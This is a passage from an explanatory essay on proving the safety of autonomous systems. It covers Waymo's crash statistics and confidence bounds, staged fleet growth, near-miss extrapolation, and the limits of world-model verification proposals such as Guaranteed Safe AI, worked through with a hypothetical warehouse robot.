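Conservative methods have since spread to automated driving, where they still depend on numbers that are hard to check. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. Their assessor is 80% sure that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They support the 90% by noting that 14% of scenarios are difficult in winter and 9% in summer, but they don't calculate it from those shares.

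If a safety monitor's log doesn't distinguish unnecessary interventions from missed ones, even an attempt to interpret it cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If the warehouse makers want to use their emergency stop's record as evidence, the log should show whether each failure was a needless stop or a missed person.

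## Can large fleets or near misses bound rare catastrophes?

A hundred warehouse robots working day and night would complete 300,000 missions in three weeks. A fleet can collect more evidence than a single machine in the same time, and driverless taxis have now travelled far enough to show how useful that evidence is for bounding rare catastrophes.

### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

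Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. If human drivers have a death rate *H* and the cars have a lower rate λ, the distance needed for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success is

*n* = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − λ)]²

For cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, this distance is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the driverless cars about 99. Chance typically shifts such a count by 10, so a shorter test could easily miss the difference. For a 5% improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles.

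The formula is unreliable for much safer cars because it assumes that the test includes many deaths. An exact calculation is more encouraging. Cars with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing a 580-million-mile test that allows two deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. By then, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over.

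### What 271 million driverless miles show

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about a week's driving short of 275 million. It groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury and publishes no separate count of deaths. Its published rates imply three crashes in this group, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, so at most three crashes in the data were fatal.

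The table gives one-sided 95% bounds, calculated with the Poisson formula from counts that the published figures imply.

| Type of crash | Waymo's count | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Human rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal, if none of the three was | 0 | 1.10 | 1.09 deaths (national, 2013) |
| Fatal, if all three were | 3 | 2.9 | 1.09 deaths (national, 2013) |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 2.9 | 21 |
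| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 36 | 161 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 76 | 377 |

If the human benchmarks are right, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is at least 86% lower than the human rate, and its rate of crashes with any injury is at least about 80% lower. Even if Waymo had no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be slightly above the national average. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

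Three crashes are far too few to check whether the same share of serious crashes is fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers, so we can't assume that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries.

For minor crashes, the reduction depends on what researchers count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes insurance data from 25.3 million miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower and bodily injury claims were 92% lower.

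### Which human drivers?

Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Its rate of 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles is 82% below its own benchmark, but would be only 13% below Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 77 reported injuries, which is about a fifth of that benchmark. The national comparison would be unfair, because that figure counts injured people on all roads, including freeways, while Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles involved in injury crashes on city streets and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. But even among Waymo's own cities, the benchmark for San Francisco is more than three times the one for Phoenix.

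Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary between cities, and its confidence intervals do not include that uncertainty. Waymo does not correct the benchmark for serious crashes in this way, so if anything that benchmark is probably too low.

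Another objection is that the average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Car age seems to explain little, since the reductions in insurance claims were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to recent models. Nobody has good data on how many miles sober drivers cover. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a separate concern, that the taxis drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The bounds apply only to those roads, whichever human drivers are used for comparison.

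Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. According to the company, a car in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian in July 2026, then swerved and hit a Waymo taxi (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). Waymo rates each crash by the worst injury in the whole sequence, so this would normally count as a serious crash for the taxi. With so few serious crashes, one more would raise the upper bound on their rate from 2.9 to 3.4 per 100 million miles.

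None of these disputes is likely to reverse the result for serious crashes, because the benchmark would have to be about seven times too high. The size of the improvement is less certain. Waymo researchers produced most of the estimates, although they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and the data are public.

### The evidence arrives after deployment

A company can collect hundreds of millions of driverless miles only by putting its cars on public roads. The next table shows the best bound on deaths that Waymo could have claimed at four points, assuming it never had a fatal crash.

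| Driverless miles | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 42 | 39 |
| 56.7 million | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 170.7 million (December 2025) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 271.3 million (June 2026) | 1.1 | 1.0 |

At 7.1 million miles, the death count alone could not rule out that the taxis were 39 times as deadly as human drivers. Passengers, pedestrians and other motorists bore that risk while the evidence accumulated. The total also combines miles from many software releases, so the bound for the latest release alone is looser.

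Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of test. It also cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, though this evidence depends on the simulator. In the simulations, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

Waymo defends early deployment with another RAND study, which found that releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument if the cars are safer, but a small fleet doesn't drive enough miles to show that they are. Very dangerous cars would be discovered soon, though. At 39 times the human death rate, they would cause about three deaths in the first 7.1 million miles, and the company could stop deploying them.

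### Growing a fleet in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how quickly a fleet can grow without exceeding a chosen risk. Like Strigini and Povyakalo, they start with an assessor's probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design fault. They then calculate the chance that no such fault causes an accident during a limited future period, which they call the *confidence horizon*.

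Suppose that the future period involves *k* times as much operation as the fleet has already completed without an accident. The chance of no accident is then at least the smallest value, for any *x* between 0 and 1, of

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

where *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have completed the past operation without an accident. If *P* is 0.9 and *k* is 3, the result is about 95%.

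For the warehouse robot, an assessor who is 90% sure that it has no dangerous fault could therefore allow 900 more missions after the first 300, with at most a 5% risk of a strike. If those are clean, the total is 1,200, and the assessor could allow another 3,600. After five such stages, the robot would have completed 307,200 clean missions. If the missions are independent and representative, that is enough to meet the owner's limit by the rule of three, without the initial 90% belief.

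The overall chance of a strike is at most 10% if the initial belief is sound, with or without stages. Staging doesn't make a faulty robot safer, but if the belief is wrong, a small fleet gives the makers a chance to find out before hundreds of robots share the fault.

The horizon is shorter in calendar time if the fleet is growing. With *k* = 5, a fleet of constant size that has run for one year without an accident can run for five more. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon is

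(√(*k* + 1) − 1) × time already elapsed

or about 17 months after the first year. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years, after which a factory adds ten a month. The horizon drops from ten years to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year limits the drop to 15.4 months.

They expect this method to suit vehicles with simple tasks in closed environments, such as a crane in a factory. For cars on public roads, they expect little initial confidence that the car is free of dangerous faults. They give an approximation for the earliest tests and extend the method to assessors who are only fairly confident that the failure probability is below some small value.

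### Sixty-two million flights

Civil aviation has grown in stages for decades. According to Rushby and colleagues, a new type of airliner might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 series had completed more than 62 million flights by 2014. They argue that certification needs to justify only about the first six months of operation, when the fleet is small, and that each period without a catastrophic failure then helps justify the next.

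Even that record is too small to show that aviation meets its target. If a certain type of catastrophic software failure had never happened in 62 million flights averaging two hours each, the upper bound on its rate would be one per 41 million hours, 24 times the permitted one per billion. Regulators require manufacturers to follow approved development practices rather than demonstrate statistically that design faults meet this target.

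Aviation accident rates have fallen for decades. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) note in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that manufacturers and airlines have to report severe incidents so that investigators can find the causes. A low past rate therefore partly reflects repairs that followed earlier accidents, and it does not automatically carry over to a new design. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded in 2019 after two fatal crashes, as an example of how wrong an assessment can be.

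Doubt about a safety assessment can account for most of the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that an accident happens once in 10 million missions, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it happens once in 100. The overall probability of an accident is then about one in 1,000 per mission. This probability falls as safe missions accumulate, because they make the higher accident rate less likely.

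### Extrapolating from near misses

A fleet records many more near misses than collisions. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small values, offers a way to estimate the collision rate from them. The usual measure for vehicles is *time to collision*, the time until contact if both parties keep their speed and direction. A tester takes the smallest value from each mission, keeps those below a threshold *u*, and fits a curve to how far they fall below it. The curve is normally a *generalized Pareto distribution*, which approximates the tail of many common distributions if the threshold is extreme enough. Extending it to zero gives

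P(collision) = P(near miss) × (1 + ξ*u*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far near misses typically fall below the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins. If ξ is zero, the last factor becomes *e*^(−*u*/σ). If ξ is negative enough, the tail ends before contact and the estimated collision rate is zero. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this approach on simulated junctions, then scales the result from the hours observed to a whole year.

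For an invented example, suppose that in 100 of the 300 physical warehouse missions, the smallest time to collision with a person was below two seconds. The best fit is ξ = 0 and σ = 0.2 seconds. The estimated strike rate is

(100/300) × *e*^(−10) = 1.5 per 100,000 missions

This estimate is close to the owner's limit, and it comes from only 300 missions. But the closest of the 100 near misses would typically have been about one second from contact, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve within that last second, where there is no data.

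| Assumption about the tail | 95% interval for the strike rate |
|---|---|
| ξ is exactly zero | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| ξ estimated from the near misses | 0 to about 1 in 700 |

The upper end of the second interval is about 140 times the owner's limit, but still several times lower than the ordinary bound of 1% from the same missions. With 30,000 missions and 10,000 near misses, the interval would shrink to roughly a factor of two either way. The rule of three requires ten times as many missions, so the method could greatly reduce testing if its assumptions hold.

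Comparisons with actual crashes are less impressive. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes a study of freeway lane changes in which Zheng and colleagues found relatively high errors between estimated and observed crash counts. Taking every near miss beyond a threshold worked better than taking only the worst one from each block of time.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applied extreme value models to data from Waymo's sensors. It had no crashes to compare with, so it checked the model against near misses of different severity. The model predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones. The error changed with severity, which is a reason to doubt the method's extrapolation to the most severe events.

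### Failures with no near miss

The extrapolation assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a near miss. In the warehouse example, the near misses come from missions in which the robot detected a person and braked, sometimes late. If the robot doesn't detect someone, it never brakes, and the distribution of late braking is irrelevant to how often that happens.

Suppose the robot overlooks a person in its path once in 100,000 missions and always hits them. This failure alone uses up the owner's limit. But there is a 74% chance that it would not occur in 30,000 missions, and the 10,000 near misses from those missions would give no evidence of it. The tester would then report a precise estimate that leaves out a cause of strikes.

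Independent measurements could reveal some of these failures. When the robot overlooks a worker who happens to step aside in time, its log shows nothing unusual, because the robot cannot calculate a time to collision with a person it has not detected. A ceiling camera would record a very close pass with no braking. The tester should analyse such passes separately from late braking, because they have a different cause and probably a different tail.

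A hidden pedestrian is an intermediate case. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a tall SUV, and a Waymo taxi braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting the child, who had minor injuries, according to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. There was little warning on that trip, but on other trips children probably step out a second earlier or later, so a large fleet could record near misses of this kind.

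Time to collision can also be the wrong measure. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo taxis had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A taxi on a closed, empty ramp may be far from any other vehicle, so the error might not appear in a log of close encounters until the taxi reaches workers or an open trench.

The recall also covered almost 4,000 vehicles, because they shared the fault. Adding vehicles does little to tighten the upper bound on how often failures occur when they depend on an event that affects the whole fleet. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left groups of Waymo taxis standing at junctions when the traffic lights went dark. The fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, but for an event that affects every taxi on the same day, those miles amount to 181 daily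 observations. If no such event happened in that time and the days are independent, the upper bound on its frequency is about one day in 60, however many taxis were on the road.

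## Does verification against a world model avoid the limits of testing?

Testers can only count failures that happen, but a mathematical proof can cover events that nobody has seen. Some AI safety researchers therefore want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before using it. The proof would refer to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the world responds to the system's actions.

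### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, sketched the idea of verifying an AI against a world model in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). According to a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, a related proposal, AI systems close to human-level generality would help build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would then train an AI inside it and formally verify that the AI respects people's broad preferences and avoids catastrophes.

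*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of such approaches. Each combines a world model with a *specification*, which defines the acceptable outcomes, and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The model should include every future effect that matters to the specification. The paper ranks world models on six levels, with a learned simulator that nobody can inspect on the second-lowest and a model proven to follow from the laws of physics on the second-highest.

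Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence. They write that if a car has driven a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is rather generous, since a car that fails exactly once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. Their main concern is that conditions change, for example if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars after getting used to them.

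ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work on the idea since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team to train specialised AI systems because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills.

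In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new plan, Ammann (2026) considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme, which ends in 2027, has moved £18 million from training models to tools for writing and checking proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Robots that work around people appear only in a long list of possible applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove widely used software and hardware correct.

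### A proof for the warehouse robot

A small example shows how such a proof works. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and no worker moves faster than 2 metres per second. At speed *V*, the robot needs *V*/2 seconds and *V*²/4 metres to stop. In that time a worker could come *V* metres closer. The robot is therefore safe if its distance *d* from the nearest person satisfies

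*d* ≥ *V*²/4 + *V*

At 2 metres per second, the required distance is 3 metres. The makers add a rule to the software that makes the robot brake instead if the main controller's next action would violate this inequality. The proof has three steps.

1. The robot starts at rest, so the right side is zero and the inequality holds.
2. If the inequality holds and the robot brakes, it continues to hold. In a very short time *t*, the robot and the worker together close the distance by at most (*V* + 2)*t*. Braking lowers the speed by 2*t*, which reduces the right side by the same (*V* + 2)*t*.
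3. If the robot does anything else, the rule has already checked that the inequality will still hold.

The inequality therefore always holds, and *d* can reach zero only when *V* is zero. The robot never hits anyone while it is moving, although a person can walk into it when it is stationary.

The proof covers every route and every crowd, including a sequence of movements that would occur once in a trillion missions. It also doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so it still holds if the makers retrain the controller. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasize that the AI system can remain uninterpretable, as long as the verifier can show that its behaviour or output is safe.

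### The premise about the world

To conclude that the real robot will not strike anyone, the makers need three premises:

1. The proof covers every behaviour of the model, however rare.
2. The model includes every behaviour of the real warehouse that could lead to a strike.
3. The specification describes the harm that the owner wants to prevent.

A small, simple program can check the first. The third could fail if a box slides off the robot onto a worker's foot, because the specification covers only collisions with the robot.

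The second premise is a claim about the world. The example assumes that the brakes always work as stated, that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, and that the robot always has an accurate measurement of the distance to the nearest person. Suppose once in 100,000 missions a worker kneels below the sensor's beam and the robot hits them. The proof is still correct, but only for a warehouse where this never happens. This hazard alone brings the risk up to the owner's limit, and 300 physical missions would have a 99.7% chance of missing it.

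If the proof limits the strike probability within the model to *b*, and a share *h* of real missions includes a relevant behaviour that the model omits, then

*p* ≤ *b* + *h*

A perfect proof reduces *b* to zero. But showing that *h* is below one in 100,000 would still take about 300,000 missions, even if observers recognized every omitted behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proven safe in the model is safe for *n* real steps with probability at least

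(1 − ε)ⁿ

At ten steps per second, the makers' 300 ten-minute missions contain 1.8 million steps. If the model was right at every step, and the steps count as independent, the 95% upper bound on ε is one in 600,000. Over the 6,000 steps of a mission, the formula then limits the probability of failure to 1%, which is the same bound the makers had before they proved anything.

The proof removes uncertainty about what the controller will do in the model, which could be most of the uncertainty if the controller is a neural network. Uncertainty remains about brakes, sensors, people and the definition of harm. Advocates of world models have several good replies, most of which are ways to justify the second premise without running 300,000 missions.

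### Evidence from other machines

The makers can use evidence from other machines as well as their own robot. The laws of motion have held in every machine anyone has built, and Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is completely accurate within certain domains. Data on a component in one product can also inform its use in another. If a manufacturer has recorded 10 million stops with the same brakes, none of them weaker than specified, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 weak stops per million.

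However, the records apply only to similar conditions. Ten million stops on dry concrete provide little information about a freshly polished floor. The laws of physics do not determine how slippery the floor is today or where a worker is kneeling. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such facts must be observed even with a perfect model of physics. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that collecting them is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling a real system.

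### Models that allow more than can happen

A safety proof based on an inaccurate model still holds in reality if the model allows everything that can happen, even if it also allows things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the proof has to cover all of them.

The warehouse proof already allows for workers who turn instantly and head straight for the robot. Its weak point is the assumption that they move no faster than 2 metres per second, since people sometimes run. The makers could raise the limit to 13 metres per second, slightly above the top speed of the best sprinters. Measurements of sprinters support this limit, so the makers would not need any warehouse missions to test it.

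But the robot has to drive more slowly. If workers can move at up to *w* metres per second and could appear *d* metres ahead, the highest speed that the proof allows is

*V* = √(*w*² + 4*d*) − *w*

| Fastest worker the model allows | Top speed if someone could appear 3 metres ahead | Top speed if someone could appear 1 metre ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s (brisk walk) | 2.0 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| 7 m/s (run) | 0.81 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
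| 13 m/s (just above the top sprinters) | 0.45 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

A robot that allows for people sprinting would need more than two hours in pallet-lined aisles to complete a mission that takes ten minutes at 2 metres per second.

Sensors are a harder problem. If the model sets no limit on how long the camera can miss a person, the robot can never safely move, so the makers have to assume a limit, such as half a second. In Fremont and colleagues' track experiment, the software lost the dummy for at least a second before the car hit it. The assumed limit is again a claim about rare events, and 300 missions can't establish it.

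*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general problem for robots in complex environments. A model that covers every unusual case must allow so many possibilities that the proven upper limit on risk is too high to be useful.

Commenters on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's defence of the approach, have made similar objections. One calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible". Another asks how anyone would build one for human psychology. The warehouse makers can avoid that question because only the positions of people's bodies matter to a collision. It is hard to think of anything as simple as a speed limit for an AI system that could harm people by persuading them.

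### Monitors and fallbacks

The robot can also check the model's assumptions while it works. A *monitor* compares the sensor readings with what the model allows and triggers a fallback, such as an emergency stop, if they don't match. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car includes monitors and backup systems that need weaker assumptions but provide weaker guarantees. Ammann describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller together.

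The guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks whether it still is. This answers the objection, from the critic who used the word "risible", that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

A good monitor could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose reality departs from the model in at most one mission in 1,000, and the monitor and fallback fail to prevent a strike in at most 1% of those missions. Departures then cause at most one strike per 100,000 missions. The makers could show each bound with 95% confidence by running about 3,000 missions without a departure and 300 staged departures without a strike. For 95% confidence in both bounds together, they would need about a quarter more of each, still far fewer than the 300,000 missions needed to test the strike rate directly.

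But the makers can only stage departures they have thought of. The monitor might miss other kinds every time, and the count from the 3,000 missions would then omit them too. For example, when a worker kneels below the beam, the sensor reports an empty aisle. That reading is consistent with the model, so the monitor does nothing.

The monitor can also react too late. If an oil patch halves the braking of a robot moving at 2 metres per second, the robot needs two seconds to stop instead of one, and the safe distance doubles from 3 metres to 6. The monitor might detect the weak braking within a tenth of a second, but its only fallback is to brake. Testing the brakes at the start of each aisle would reveal a wet floor but not an oil patch further along.

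### Separate guarantees for each part

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend dividing a large proof into smaller ones about components. Each component gets a *contract*, which states what it must do and under which conditions. The brakes' contract might specify a certain deceleration on certain floors, and the camera's might require it to report everyone within 10 metres. If a strike can happen only when some component violates its contract, the strike rate is at most the sum of the components' violation rates.

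If four components share the owner's limit equally, each may break its contract in one mission in 400,000. For 95% confidence in all four limits together, each component needs about 1.75 million trials without a failure. That is more trials than before, but they can be much shorter. If the robot brakes for a person once per mission and a bench test takes ten seconds, one test rig would finish testing the brakes in about 200 days, while a single robot would take almost six years to complete 300,000 missions.

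Backup components could reduce the testing needed even further. If two components each fail at most once in *n* uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in *n*² uses. But independence is as hard to demonstrate for components as for separately written programs.

The contracts can also miss interactions between components. The camera and brakes might each pass every test separately, the camera on a stationary bench and the brakes with no camera attached. But when the robot brakes hard, the camera mount could tip forward, leaving only the floor in view for half a second. The robot could then hit someone even though both components met their contracts. A few trials of the whole robot with a dummy would probably reveal this, but a rarer interaction would take many more trials to find.

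The seL4 microkernel, a formally verified core for an operating system, is an example from computer security. Ammann reports that it withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software is well suited to proof because engineers designed the processor it runs on and know its rules. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, and propose extending the proofs to cover sensors, memory and processors.

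### What critics and supporters disagree about

Dickson compares these hopes with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the program. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%, which is valuable but far from a guarantee.

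Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them matches the one described in the proof. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Physical trials have an advantage because they test the actual robot, with any defects it has. Ammann lists the same question as an open problem for proofs that pass from one organization to another.

The dispute is sharpest over biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise calls the necessary biology "wildly past the state of the art". A reader of Dickson's post replies that Dalrymple and colleagues suggested something narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain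 pathogens. That seems much more feasible, but the machine could still make a dangerous pathogen that the proof doesn't cover.

Dickson describes supporters as expecting failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñé objects that a specification can allow a stated probability of harm. The correction is fair because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* explicitly includes proven limits on probabilities. But a probability calculated in the model is only as reliable as the model, so Dickson's main objection remains.

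Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can then test, monitor and dispute each assumption separately. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate models are possible. That argument is weaker for accidents, because a robot can hit a kneeling worker without any plan.

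Testing instead requires the makers to assume that future missions will resemble the ones they sampled, but they don't need a list of hazards. A random mission may cross a polished floor even if no one thought of that hazard, whereas a model contains only what came from its builders or their data.

Better AI could make proofs much easier to produce. Ammann expects trust in a verified system to depend increasingly on its specification and assumptions, which people would have to audit carefully. Dickson agrees that AI will probably help prove theorems, but sees little evidence that it will soon solve the harder problems of modelling and measurement.

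### Provable probabilistic safety

He et al. propose a compromise between proof and testing. They consider it impractical to prove that a complex robot is safe in every scenario. Under *provable probabilistic safety*, developers instead prove that the robot's failure rate is below a threshold θ, and lower the threshold as the robot improves.

They first look for a set of scenarios, Ω, in which formal methods can rule out any failure. For all other scenarios, they sample from a simulator and require that

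simulated failure rate + sampling error + robot-model error + environment-model error < θ

The sampling error comes from running a finite number of simulations. The next two terms measure how much the estimate changes because the simulated robot and its surroundings differ from the real ones. The real failure rate outside Ω cannot exceed the simulated rate plus the sizes of all three errors.

Setting aside the verified set Ω makes the simulations far more efficient. Suppose Ω contains 99.9% of the warehouse missions, and all the simulated strikes fall in the remaining 0.1%. If the makers do all 10 million runs on that 0.1%, they should see about 10,000 strikes instead of 10. But He and colleagues' supplementary proof shows that setting Ω aside reduces only the sampling error. The other two errors stay the same, because scenarios that cannot end in failure contribute nothing to them.

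For the warehouse, the simulated rate of one strike per million missions leaves at most nine per million for the three errors combined, but the bound from the 300 physical missions is 10,000 per million. He and colleagues suggest comparing simulated with real scenarios and refining the simulator where the two differ most, but they acknowledge that the model errors are difficult to calculate. The makers would also have to repeat the verification after each software update.

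The failure threshold determines whether a simulator is needed at all. For robots that handle objects, He and colleagues cite a threshold of one failure per 10,000 items. A robot could demonstrate that with about 30,000 picks without a failure, which would take three or four days at ten seconds each. For aircraft, they cite one failure per billion flight hours. The two model errors together would have to be smaller than that rate, which is far too small to check by counting real failures.
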